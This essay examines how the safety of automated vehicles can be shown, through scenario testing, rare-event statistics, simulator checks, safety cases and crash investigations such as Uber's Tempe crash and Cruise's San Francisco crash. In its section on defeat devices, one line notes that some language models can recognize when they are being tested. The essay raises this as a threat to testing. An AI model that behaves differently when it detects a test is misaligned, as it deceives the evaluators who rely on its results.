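| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Everything missing from the catalog | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.50 |

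A tester who measured the cut-ins and pedestrians perfectly would report 0.15 crashes per million miles, but the true figure is 0.65. The car does worst in the scenarios missing from the test, partly because their absence meant its developer never practiced them.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even 100% coverage of a scenario catalog leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage measures which situations the testers have tried. To turn results into a crash rate, the testers also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road, and this frequency is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a way to compare a set of test scenarios with real operating conditions while allowing for that uncertainty.

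Fixing dozens of faults may not make a car much safer, because each fault might cause a failure only very rarely. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs," each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Whether scenario tests find a dangerous fault sooner than ordinary driving does depends on how common the affected scenario is in real driving. Suppose a fault affects one of ten scenario types, and the testers can run 1,000 tests. If they divide the tests equally, that type gets 100. A random sample of 1,000 real encounters would include it about 10 times if it makes up 1% of encounters, and about 500 times if it makes up half. Scenario testing is therefore the better method in the first case, and random sampling is better in the second.

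### Estimating what nobody has seen

It may be possible to estimate how often a car will meet situations that nobody has recorded, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. According to Good, Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating kinds of program behavior as an ecologist treats species.

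The Good-Turing estimate is

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. To see why it works, remove one observation from the log and check whether the rest of the log still contains its kind. If that kind appeared only once, it doesn't, so the observation would have been a surprise. If the tester repeats this for every observation, the fraction of surprises is f₁ / n. That fraction is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a surprise as well.

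Suppose a developer logs a million miles, counting each mile as one observation, and finds 200 kinds of situation that appeared exactly once. The chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is about 200 in a million, or about one every 5,000 miles. If 1,000 cars then drove 100 miles each in a day, they would meet about 20 new kinds. Many of these would be harmless, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

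*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has exposed no errors, the same estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. This limit could contribute to the evidence on unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 requires, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*.

But the answer depends on how finely the developer sorts its observations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies a version of the method to recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting one dataset by activity alone gave 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity gave 78. With an even finer sorting, about 95% of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

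Driving logs have the same problem, because "pedestrian crossing" could be one kind of situation or hundreds, depending on the light, the weather and what the person is carrying. A developer could make the share of unseen situations look small by using broad categories, so a regulator would have to fix the categories first. The formula itself is less of a worry, since *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that its bias shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. The log also has to come from the conditions in which the cars will operate, because a summer log is a poor guide to how many new situations they will meet in winter.

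In a 2018 talk, Koopman (2018) used a pair of examples to show why the number of rare kinds matters. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer drives a billion test miles. The developer therefore sees about 1,000 surprises in either case, but gains very different amounts from fixing them:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
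|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| What the developer sees | Every kind, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Result of fixing what it saw | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The developer could use the Good-Turing count to tell which case it was in. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would appear just once in the log, but with 100,000, nearly every kind in the log would. In the second case, the developer should expect new surprises about as often as before. Koopman suspected that real roads have this kind of heavy tail but put a question mark after the claim. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if they do, a developer may never reach safety just by driving the system and fixing each failure.

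### Making dangerous moments common

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that when one car follows another, sudden braking by the lead car causes a collision only near the edge of safe operation. The Michigan assessment made dangerous moments like this more common, then reweighted the results to correct for this.

In an earlier study from the same university, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), researchers used AI to control the surrounding vehicles and trained it to decide when they should make a dangerous move. Such training is normally difficult because nearly all driving data come from moments with no danger, from which the software learns nothing about crashes. In one experiment, the researchers therefore discarded over 99% of the time steps and trained on the rest.

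On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 310 runs with the trained traffic and once in 6.3 million runs with ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 runs on average with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million with ordinary traffic.

They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one to reach the same precision. They calculated that the ordinary method would have needed over 20 million tests on each, so the speedup was on the order of 100,000 times.

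This greatly reduces the sample-size problem, but only for dangers that the traffic model contains. Feng and colleagues mainly modeled moving vehicles and road layouts, and they mention that others could add weather. If the model gives a situation no chance of occurring, it will never come up, no matter how many tests the researchers run. The weights also depend on the model. If drivers run red lights ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimate will count the resulting crashes at a tenth of their proper weight.

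### Trusting the simulator

Simulation lets testers repeat a case exactly and try things that would be too dangerous on the road. But in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car parts maker Bosch says that engineers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less road testing. He thinks simulation works better for known triggering conditions than for unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

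Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of a simulator. Testers run comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, then compare how often something goes wrong. In their made-up example, the car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must give at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. It reaches only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. It passes after engineers improve it and the simulated near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

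The check is informative in this example because near-misses are common. The testers would learn very little about deaths from it, since 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include none, and even a poor simulator could match that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with rare failures and add that similar failure rates can come from very different failures. Before trusting a simulator, they would also want evidence about its physical models and how well it was developed. A regulator who accepts simulated test results therefore relies partly on the simulator developer's engineering process.

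### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can design a product around a published test, and some have cheated. The US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had installed software in diesel cars to detect when they were undergoing an emissions test, as the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes. The software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

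The EPA issued its first notice of violation to Volkswagen on September 18, 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reported that nearly half a million cars were involved. The oldest were from model year 2009, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so the defeat device software had gone undetected for years.

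Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions defeat devices by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that EPA then told manufacturers it would add checks for such devices to its confirmatory testing.

An automated car has cameras and often a detailed map, so it would have many ways to recognize a test track. Some language models can also recognize tests. But a test can become misleading even without fraud. If engineers adjust the software whenever it fails a published cut-in case, the car may end up handling those cases much better than similar unpublished ones.

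Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a range of speeds and distances, then drawing the actual cases at random on the day of the test, so that the developer has to prepare for the whole range. Testers would still need many cases, though. If a car fails in 1% of the range, 30 random tests have only a 26% chance of catching a failure, and it takes about 300 tests to reach 95%.

Drawing test cases at random from a catalog doesn't uncover kinds of situations that the rule-maker never thought of. Randomizing the cases also won't help if the car detects that it is on a test track. Testers would then have to observe it on public roads, as the West Virginia researchers did with diesel cars.

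Secret tests would fit badly with self-certification in the United States because they probably would not give manufacturers enough certainty. Publishing the range of scenarios and fixing the scoring rule might provide it.

### A test as a minimum

Supporters of testing can accept most of these criticisms and still want a test. Henry Liu proposed a driving exam to keep incompetent vehicles off the road, which requires much less evidence than proving that a vehicle is safer than a human driver.

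A car that crashed about every 332 miles, as Autoware.Universe did in the Michigan simulation, would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 ordinary miles without a crash, according to the formula for failure-free miles. The same formula gives about 4 million miles without an injury to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock agree that a developer could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates with a few million miles if its cars had no failures.

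In the same University of York article, Burton quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A minimum test only has to show that bugs are present. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate systems are incompetent, and that a test rejects 18 of them along with 4 of the 80 competent ones. Only 2 of the 78 systems that pass are incompetent, so the share of incompetent systems has fallen from 20% to under 3%. The test is useful even though it hasn't shown that any of the remaining systems drives better than a person.

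This is the best argument for behavioral tests. It holds even if the problem of unseen scenarios isn't solved, as long as people treat a pass as a minimum. If buyers or courts take a federal pass as proof that a car is as safe as a human driver, they are assuming something that would take hundreds of millions of miles to show from driving data alone.

### When the software changes

Frequent software updates make the mileage requirement even harder to meet. Burton uses German figures to show that a developer would have to drive 11.6 million kilometers without a collision to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, an average of 3.85 million kilometers between collisions. The developer would then have to start again after every change to the function or its environment.

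Even the imaginary fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would have the same problem. If its developer updated the software every six weeks, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles on each version, a sixteenth of the distance needed to compare that version's death rate with that of human drivers.

Restarting testing from zero is too strict for an update that only changes the color of a menu. But it is hard to tell whether an update to a neural network is harmless, because retraining it to recognize school buses may also change how it responds to other vehicles. Zhao and colleagues note that updates can break the assumption of a constant failure rate, although simple models that rely on it may still be useful approximations. Bayesian methods can combine new results with what the developer already knows about the car, but nobody has settled how much confidence that earlier knowledge deserves.

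A practical advantage of behavioral tests is that a developer can rerun a set of simulated cases after each update much sooner than its fleet could drive another 275 million miles. A regulator could require these reruns. Passing again is evidence that the update has not worsened the behavior those cases cover, but it is much weaker evidence about everything else. Rerunning the same cases also gives the developer another chance to tune its software to them. Using new random cases would reduce this problem.

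New roads and roadworks, which Zhao and colleagues mention, also change how often a car meets each kind of scenario. A passing result can therefore become outdated even if the software stays the same.

### Whether scores predict crashes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of several commercial driverless systems' test scores with their later crash rates. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the statistical work on automated vehicle safety and found that most of it dealt with mileage. The studies of scenarios typically estimated failure rates in particular situations, without combining them into a rate for the whole ODD. Their paper offers models for combining these rates but doesn't test the models against real crashes.

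Comparing test scores with crash rates would be difficult because so few companies run large driverless fleets. If a regulator ranked three fleets by test score and then by crash rate, the rankings would match by luck one time in six. With five fleets, they would match by luck only one time in 120, but the regulator would need a reliable crash rate for each fleet. A fleet that crashed at the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles would have to drive about 50 million miles before the regulator could estimate its rate to within 20%. The fleets would also have to drive in similar places, or the regulator would have to adjust for the difference.

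Researchers could get more data by comparing successive versions of one company's software, or by matching each skill to the crashes it should prevent. If cars that barely pass the cut-in test later have more cut-in crashes than cars that pass easily, the test measures something useful. To find out, NHTSA would need developers to report which software version was driving in each crash and how many miles that version had driven.

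## Whether a good process or argument shows that a system is safe

Nobody has shown that high test scores predict fewer crashes, and the evidence for process standards has a similar gap. Engineers have relied on these standards for decades, but researchers have rarely measured whether software developed to a standard fails less often than it otherwise would.

### What is known about software standards

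*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council expert committee's report on American software certification, found that this evidence was "hard to come by" for existing schemes and that their record was mixed.

Some of the committee's most direct comparisons came from computer security. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, independent laboratories evaluate products at one of seven levels, and the higher levels require more documentation, testing and control over development. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on an evaluation of Windows 2000 at level 4, the highest that commercial products usually seek. Before it had completed any evaluation, Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities. The committee also cites a database product that had completed several evaluations but had more vulnerabilities than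 a competitor that had completed none.

These comparisons involve very few products, and attackers may have tried harder to break into some than others. They still show that a certificate can be a poor guide to security. At the levels that most products reach, the evaluators largely read documents written for them and check security features, which the committee compares to judging a building's security by its door locks. But Microsoft achieved its improvement by changing its development process. Its engineers listed the ways an attacker might get in and used programs that search code for errors. The example therefore counts against the practices that the certificate rewarded, not against disciplined development in general.

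DO-178B, the 1992 standard for aircraft software, set stricter requirements for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, than for Level B, whose failure would be severely hazardous. If the extra work were effective, Level A software would contain fewer defects. The committee cites a 2001 study in which Andy German and Gavin Mooney found no discernible difference. Software at both levels contained serious, safety-related defects.

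The main extra requirement at Level A is a demanding form of test coverage. Suppose a program brakes if it detects an obstacle and either the gap is short or the closing speed is high. The tester has to show that each of the three conditions can change the decision on its own, which takes at least four tests. In a survey that the committee cites, 59% of respondents said that this testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did. The study compared two strict levels with each other, though, so it doesn't show that ordinary commercial development is as good as either.

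### Why aviation's record does not settle the question

Supporters of process standards can point out that investigators have implicated software in only a handful of aviation incidents. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway explain that this doesn't show the standards kept the number low, because careful developers may follow the standards and also write good software without the first causing the second. Several participants at a workshop they organized in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard.

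Researchers also have almost no comparison group, because DO-178B became the usual standard for civil aircraft worldwide. Even if they had one, accidents would probably be too rare to reveal a standard's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a standard halves the accident rate, researchers would need about 70 accidents in total across two groups with equal flying time.

The National Research Council suggests safety culture as another explanation. People who write aircraft software know that many lives depend on it, and they tend to be cautious and welcome criticism. A standard may help create that attitude. One engineer told the committee that managers in his department became more open to better practices once they had to spend money on safety. But if safety comes mostly from the culture, a new driverless car company could produce the same documents and get much less benefit from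 them.

Graydon and Holloway describe smaller studies that could help. Researchers could compare the number of dangerous faults in software at different safety levels, ask several assessors to interpret the same requirement, or hide known errors in code and count how many the reviewers find. Data and participants are hard to get because companies worry that competitors or opposing lawyers would use their defect records, and working engineers have little time to volunteer.

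Koopman responds to the shortage of evidence by keeping the standards. A new robotaxi fleet has driven too few miles to reveal its death rate, so anyone deciding whether to allow more cars needs another way to predict their safety. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose using conformance to industry standards as part of that prediction. This is a reasonable way to use weak evidence, because a regulator has good reason to refuse more cars from a developer that skipped its hazard analysis, even though completing the analysis would not show that the cars are safe.

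### The hazard rating behind the Boeing 737 MAX

Software can meet its specification and still cause a disaster, because the specification may be wrong. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding bugs accounted for only 3% of the failures that software developers caused. Mistakes about what the software should do are much more common.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. Boeing had to rate the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Its engineers assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds, so they rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic."

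American certification guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as major, which permitted a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the system. ISO 26262's controllability rating similarly lets a developer take fewer precautions against a fault that people can easily deal with.

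Boeing checked its assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulation moved the tail without reproducing the warnings that a faulty sensor would also set off. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who checked compliance for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew this but did not tell the agency.

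The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a bad sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots also dealt with several alarms.

Boeing had the hazard analysis, rating and approval that the process required. But the analysis began with a wrong assumption, and much of the later work took the rating as given. Delegation made the mistake harder to catch. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification didn't know. A realistic simulator test with ordinary airline pilots and all the alarms would have checked the assumption directly.

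The developer of a driverless car makes a similar assumption if it rates an unwanted stop as controllable because the driver behind can brake. An auditor who only checks that the rating table is complete won't find out whether drivers brake in time.

### The Nimrod safety case

The National Research Council recommended that developers make explicit claims about their software and support them with evidence. This approach is close to a safety case, which should make an assumption like Boeing's easier to see and challenge. But reviewers can miss a danger even when the documents mention it.

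On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe and caught fire in Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The fire killed all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed many failures over several decades, including a safety case completed 18 months before the fire.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had worked on the safety case for nearly four years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified," according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those left unresolved. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

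In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its base had helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. He had found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and auditors checked the procedure more than the substance. An earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had heard that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

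Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable." He wanted the military to write its own, keep them short and give maintenance crews a major role. He also proposed calling them "risk cases," so that people would explain how they control the risks instead of assuming the aircraft is safe. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, but that doesn't show that later safety cases were better.

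The Nimrod example applies only partly to driverless cars. Its safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, when changes were expensive and people were used to the aircraft. A car developer can write its safety case while there is still time to move a sensor or lower a speed limit. But a company that has already announced a launch date may be just as reluctant to find a serious problem.

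### Whether arguing for safety biases the people involved

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages this kind of mistake. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount evidence against it. Engineers given this task will look for reasons to think the system is safe. A regulator who reads their argument may adopt the same outlook when it should be challenging them. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

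She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement." The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules. It would be fairer to compare similar platforms under different rules, or the same platforms before and after the rules changed.

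Other safety engineers questioned the psychological explanation. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a safety engineering mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, it didn't badly affect the engineers to whom aviation regulators delegate approval work. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), accepted that regulators might wrongly approve more systems under safety cases, but doubted that the cause should be called confirmation bias.

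Ladkin's example looks less reassuring since the 737 MAX crashes. They show that people can accept a convenient assumption under a conventional certification process too, so replacing safety cases with prescribed steps wouldn't remove the problem. Commercial pressure could also have kept people silent, so the crashes don't prove that confirmation bias was responsible.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, consider confirmation bias a credible risk, although they belong to a University of York research group that develops safety case methods. They also say the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is poor, consisting mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of projects that went well. They think researchers should ask when a safety case works better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. The studies of aircraft software suggest that those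 alternatives don't have much evidence behind them either.

### Building doubt into the argument

Assurance 2.0, a method presented with supporting software in NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024), is meant to counter this bias. It requires developers to search for reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. They may find evidence against the defeater, change the system or the claim, or state that some risk remains.

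Evidence is only useful if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Probability theory expresses this as

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a car reliably detects children, and the developer can choose between two tests. (The figures are invented.)

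| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Reviewer's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child-sized dummy in an empty lot at noon | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Children in varied clothing at dusk, partly hidden | 95% | 10% | 90% |

A developer who wants a pass will prefer the noon test because the car is more likely to pass it whether or not the claim is true. For the same reason, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass. Ten such tests would make the safety case look more impressive, but if they all repeated the same easy conditions, the other nine would add little to the first.

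The method's weakness is that the people looking for defeaters may stop at those they can answer. The team that prepared the Nimrod safety case delivered it despite having a list of unresolved hazards. An outsider who gets credit for finding problems would help. Nobody has yet shown that systems assured in this way have fewer accidents, so for now the only support for Assurance 2.0 is the reasoning behind it.

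### The car makers' objections

In its February comments on the draft UN regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that process rules set no "safety performance floor" and depend on individual judgment. It also told NHTSA that no country or region had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft required.

The draft also gave no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. It did not specify reviewers' qualifications or who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a safety case and the car later proved dangerous. Manufacturers had to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft did not say how many scenarios would be enough.

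The group has an obvious interest, since its members would pay for the reviews and have to disclose their designs. Its proposals would reduce outside checking. It wants manufacturers to be able to use internal reviewers, opposes government review before deployment, and suggests that authorities might audit a manufacturer's tests instead of running their own. But it supported adopting the regulation, called the safety case "a valuable tool," and said that the safety case, rather than the safety management system, should be the real proof of safety.

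The objection that a safety case sets no minimum level of safety is correct unless someone limits the risk that the company may accept. A regulator could add such a limit, or a minimum set of tests, while keeping the safety case.

The claim about capacity is harder to judge because the group offers no survey of what authorities can do, but the 737 MAX gives some reason to take the claim seriously. An authority without enough experts of its own has to rely on the manufacturer's, and may learn only what the manufacturer decides to tell it.

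American law creates another difficulty, especially for methods that require developers to record their doubts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that people suing a manufacturer could obtain its safety documents, and it asked for legal protection so that internal analyses could not be used as admissions in court. If an engineer writes that the car may miss children at dusk, that record helps the reviewer, but it might also help a future plaintiff. Legal protection might make developers more candid, but it could also deprive injured people of evidence that the company knew about the danger.

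### What happens when outsiders check

Independent assessors are the usual answer to concerns about judgment and bias, but their record is mixed. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The inquiry nevertheless found a "wholesale failure" by all three organizations involved, including QinetiQ, as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*.

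Assessors sometimes refuse to certify software. IIoT World's *Successful Software Safety Certification* describes research from 2010 in which only three of 12 software assessments under two industrial safety standards had ended in a certificate. Nobody followed the rejected products to see whether they were more dangerous than the certified ones. The success rate was much higher by 2016, which could mean that developers had improved or that assessors had become easier to satisfy.

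Assessors also disagree with one another, as the car makers feared. In the aviation survey that the National Research Council cites, 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Regulators responded with more detailed guidance and special training, which the committee says made evaluations more standardized. This also made the rules more prescriptive, which reduced the flexibility that attracts developers to safety cases. Authorities applying UN Regulation 185 may also have to give up some flexibility to make their evaluations more consistent.

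### Letting evidence from the road overrule the argument

A safety case is more credible if events on the road can prove it wrong. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional approach in which engineers finish the argument before the system enters service, and having to change it afterward implies that it was invalid from the start. Denney, Menzies and Pai, of NASA Ames, are developing a dynamic approach in which engineers keep updating the argument using safety performance indicators.

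The dynamic approach suits software that changes often. The National Research Council reports that faulty software caused 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that in 192 of them developers had introduced the defect during maintenance. A safety case that nobody updated after the first release would not have covered most of those defects.

But an indicator only helps if someone acts on it. The first 737 MAX crash was strong evidence against Boeing's assumption about pilots. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency and Boeing relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the aircraft kept flying until after the second crash. The developer and regulator of a driverless fleet could agree in advance that the cars will slow down, avoid certain roads or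 stop operating when an indicator passes its limit. The decision would then depend less on people who have reasons to wait.

Confirmatory tests can reveal a false claim before anyone is hurt, provided that they check the assumption most likely to be wrong. Common Criteria evaluators could try to break into the products they certified, yet those products were no more secure than others. Boeing's simulator sessions left out the alarms that would confuse a crew. For a driverless car, a reviewer could pick the developer's least-supported claim, such as that the car detects children at dusk, and choose the test without telling the developer beforehand. UN Regulation 185 would allow authorities to run their own tests, but it is not yet in force, so there are no results showing how often such tests would overturn a safety case.

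## What the record of driverless cars shows

Investigators have documented several failures of driverless cars in enough detail to ask which kind of check would have exposed the fault beforehand. Because tests are easy to design for a crash that has already happened, it is fairer to ask whether a tester, auditor or reviewer had a reason to look for the fault at the time.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

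On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving across the road. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

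The system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second because Uber worried about violent stops for false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during that second. By then it was too late to avoid her, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Braking immediately would have helped little under Uber's settings, which limited both how hard the car could brake (7 meters per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. To avoid her, the system needed to detect earlier that she was crossing.

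The operator was supposed to make up for such weaknesses, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible interference between Volvo's radar and Uber's.

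A behavioral test would probably have exposed the software's weakness. After the crash, the British group Thatcham Research sent a dummy with a bicycle across the path of an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The car's factory braking system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly. Such a test was easy to think of, since Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers and the company trained them with moving dummies. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

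But Uber expected the software to fail sometimes and relied on the operator to intervene. It was not asking anyone to certify a finished car, and a test of the car would not have examined the operator. An audit of Uber's safety management would have been more useful, because an auditor could easily have found that Uber had no safety plan and rarely reviewed its videos of operators. A narrower audit under ISO 26262 might have missed the problem, since the system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

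A safety case would have had to claim that the operator could take over in time. A reviewer could have challenged that claim with decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation. Uber also had a warning of its own, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

The NTSB told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It also asked NHTSA to require companies that test automated cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. At the time, 16 companies had submitted voluntary reports, while 62 held permits to test in California.

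### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis without anyone at the wheel when one of them dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | A woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
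| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends its steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was moving the car out of traffic. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

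Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical report, concluded that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman, drawing on the same report, is more critical, noting that the car's tracking of her became inconsistent two seconds before it hit her, although the Nissan had just struck her a few feet away. The car had also not accounted for a possible collision between her and the Nissan, even though it had predicted that their paths would cross.

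According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed where it was with the new software. NHTSA also examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, and in each the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

A driving exam could have tested what the Cruise car does when somebody is lying under it, even though an exam is unlikely to include a pedestrian thrown by another car. Cruise employees called the idea that the car should have tracked the pedestrian thrown by the Nissan an "insane hypothetical," but a person can end up under a car after many kinds of collision. NHTSA's voluntary guidance had listed behavior after a crash as a safety topic since 2017. A tester could have placed a dummy low in front of the car, let the car hit it,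 and checked whether the car then stayed still.

The table also shows that the car had earlier more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone in time. Koopman argues that this conflicted with California's rule on slowing for people in crosswalks. A test that counted only collisions, as the Michigan assessment's pass mark does, would have missed this acceleration, since she left the lane before the car arrived.

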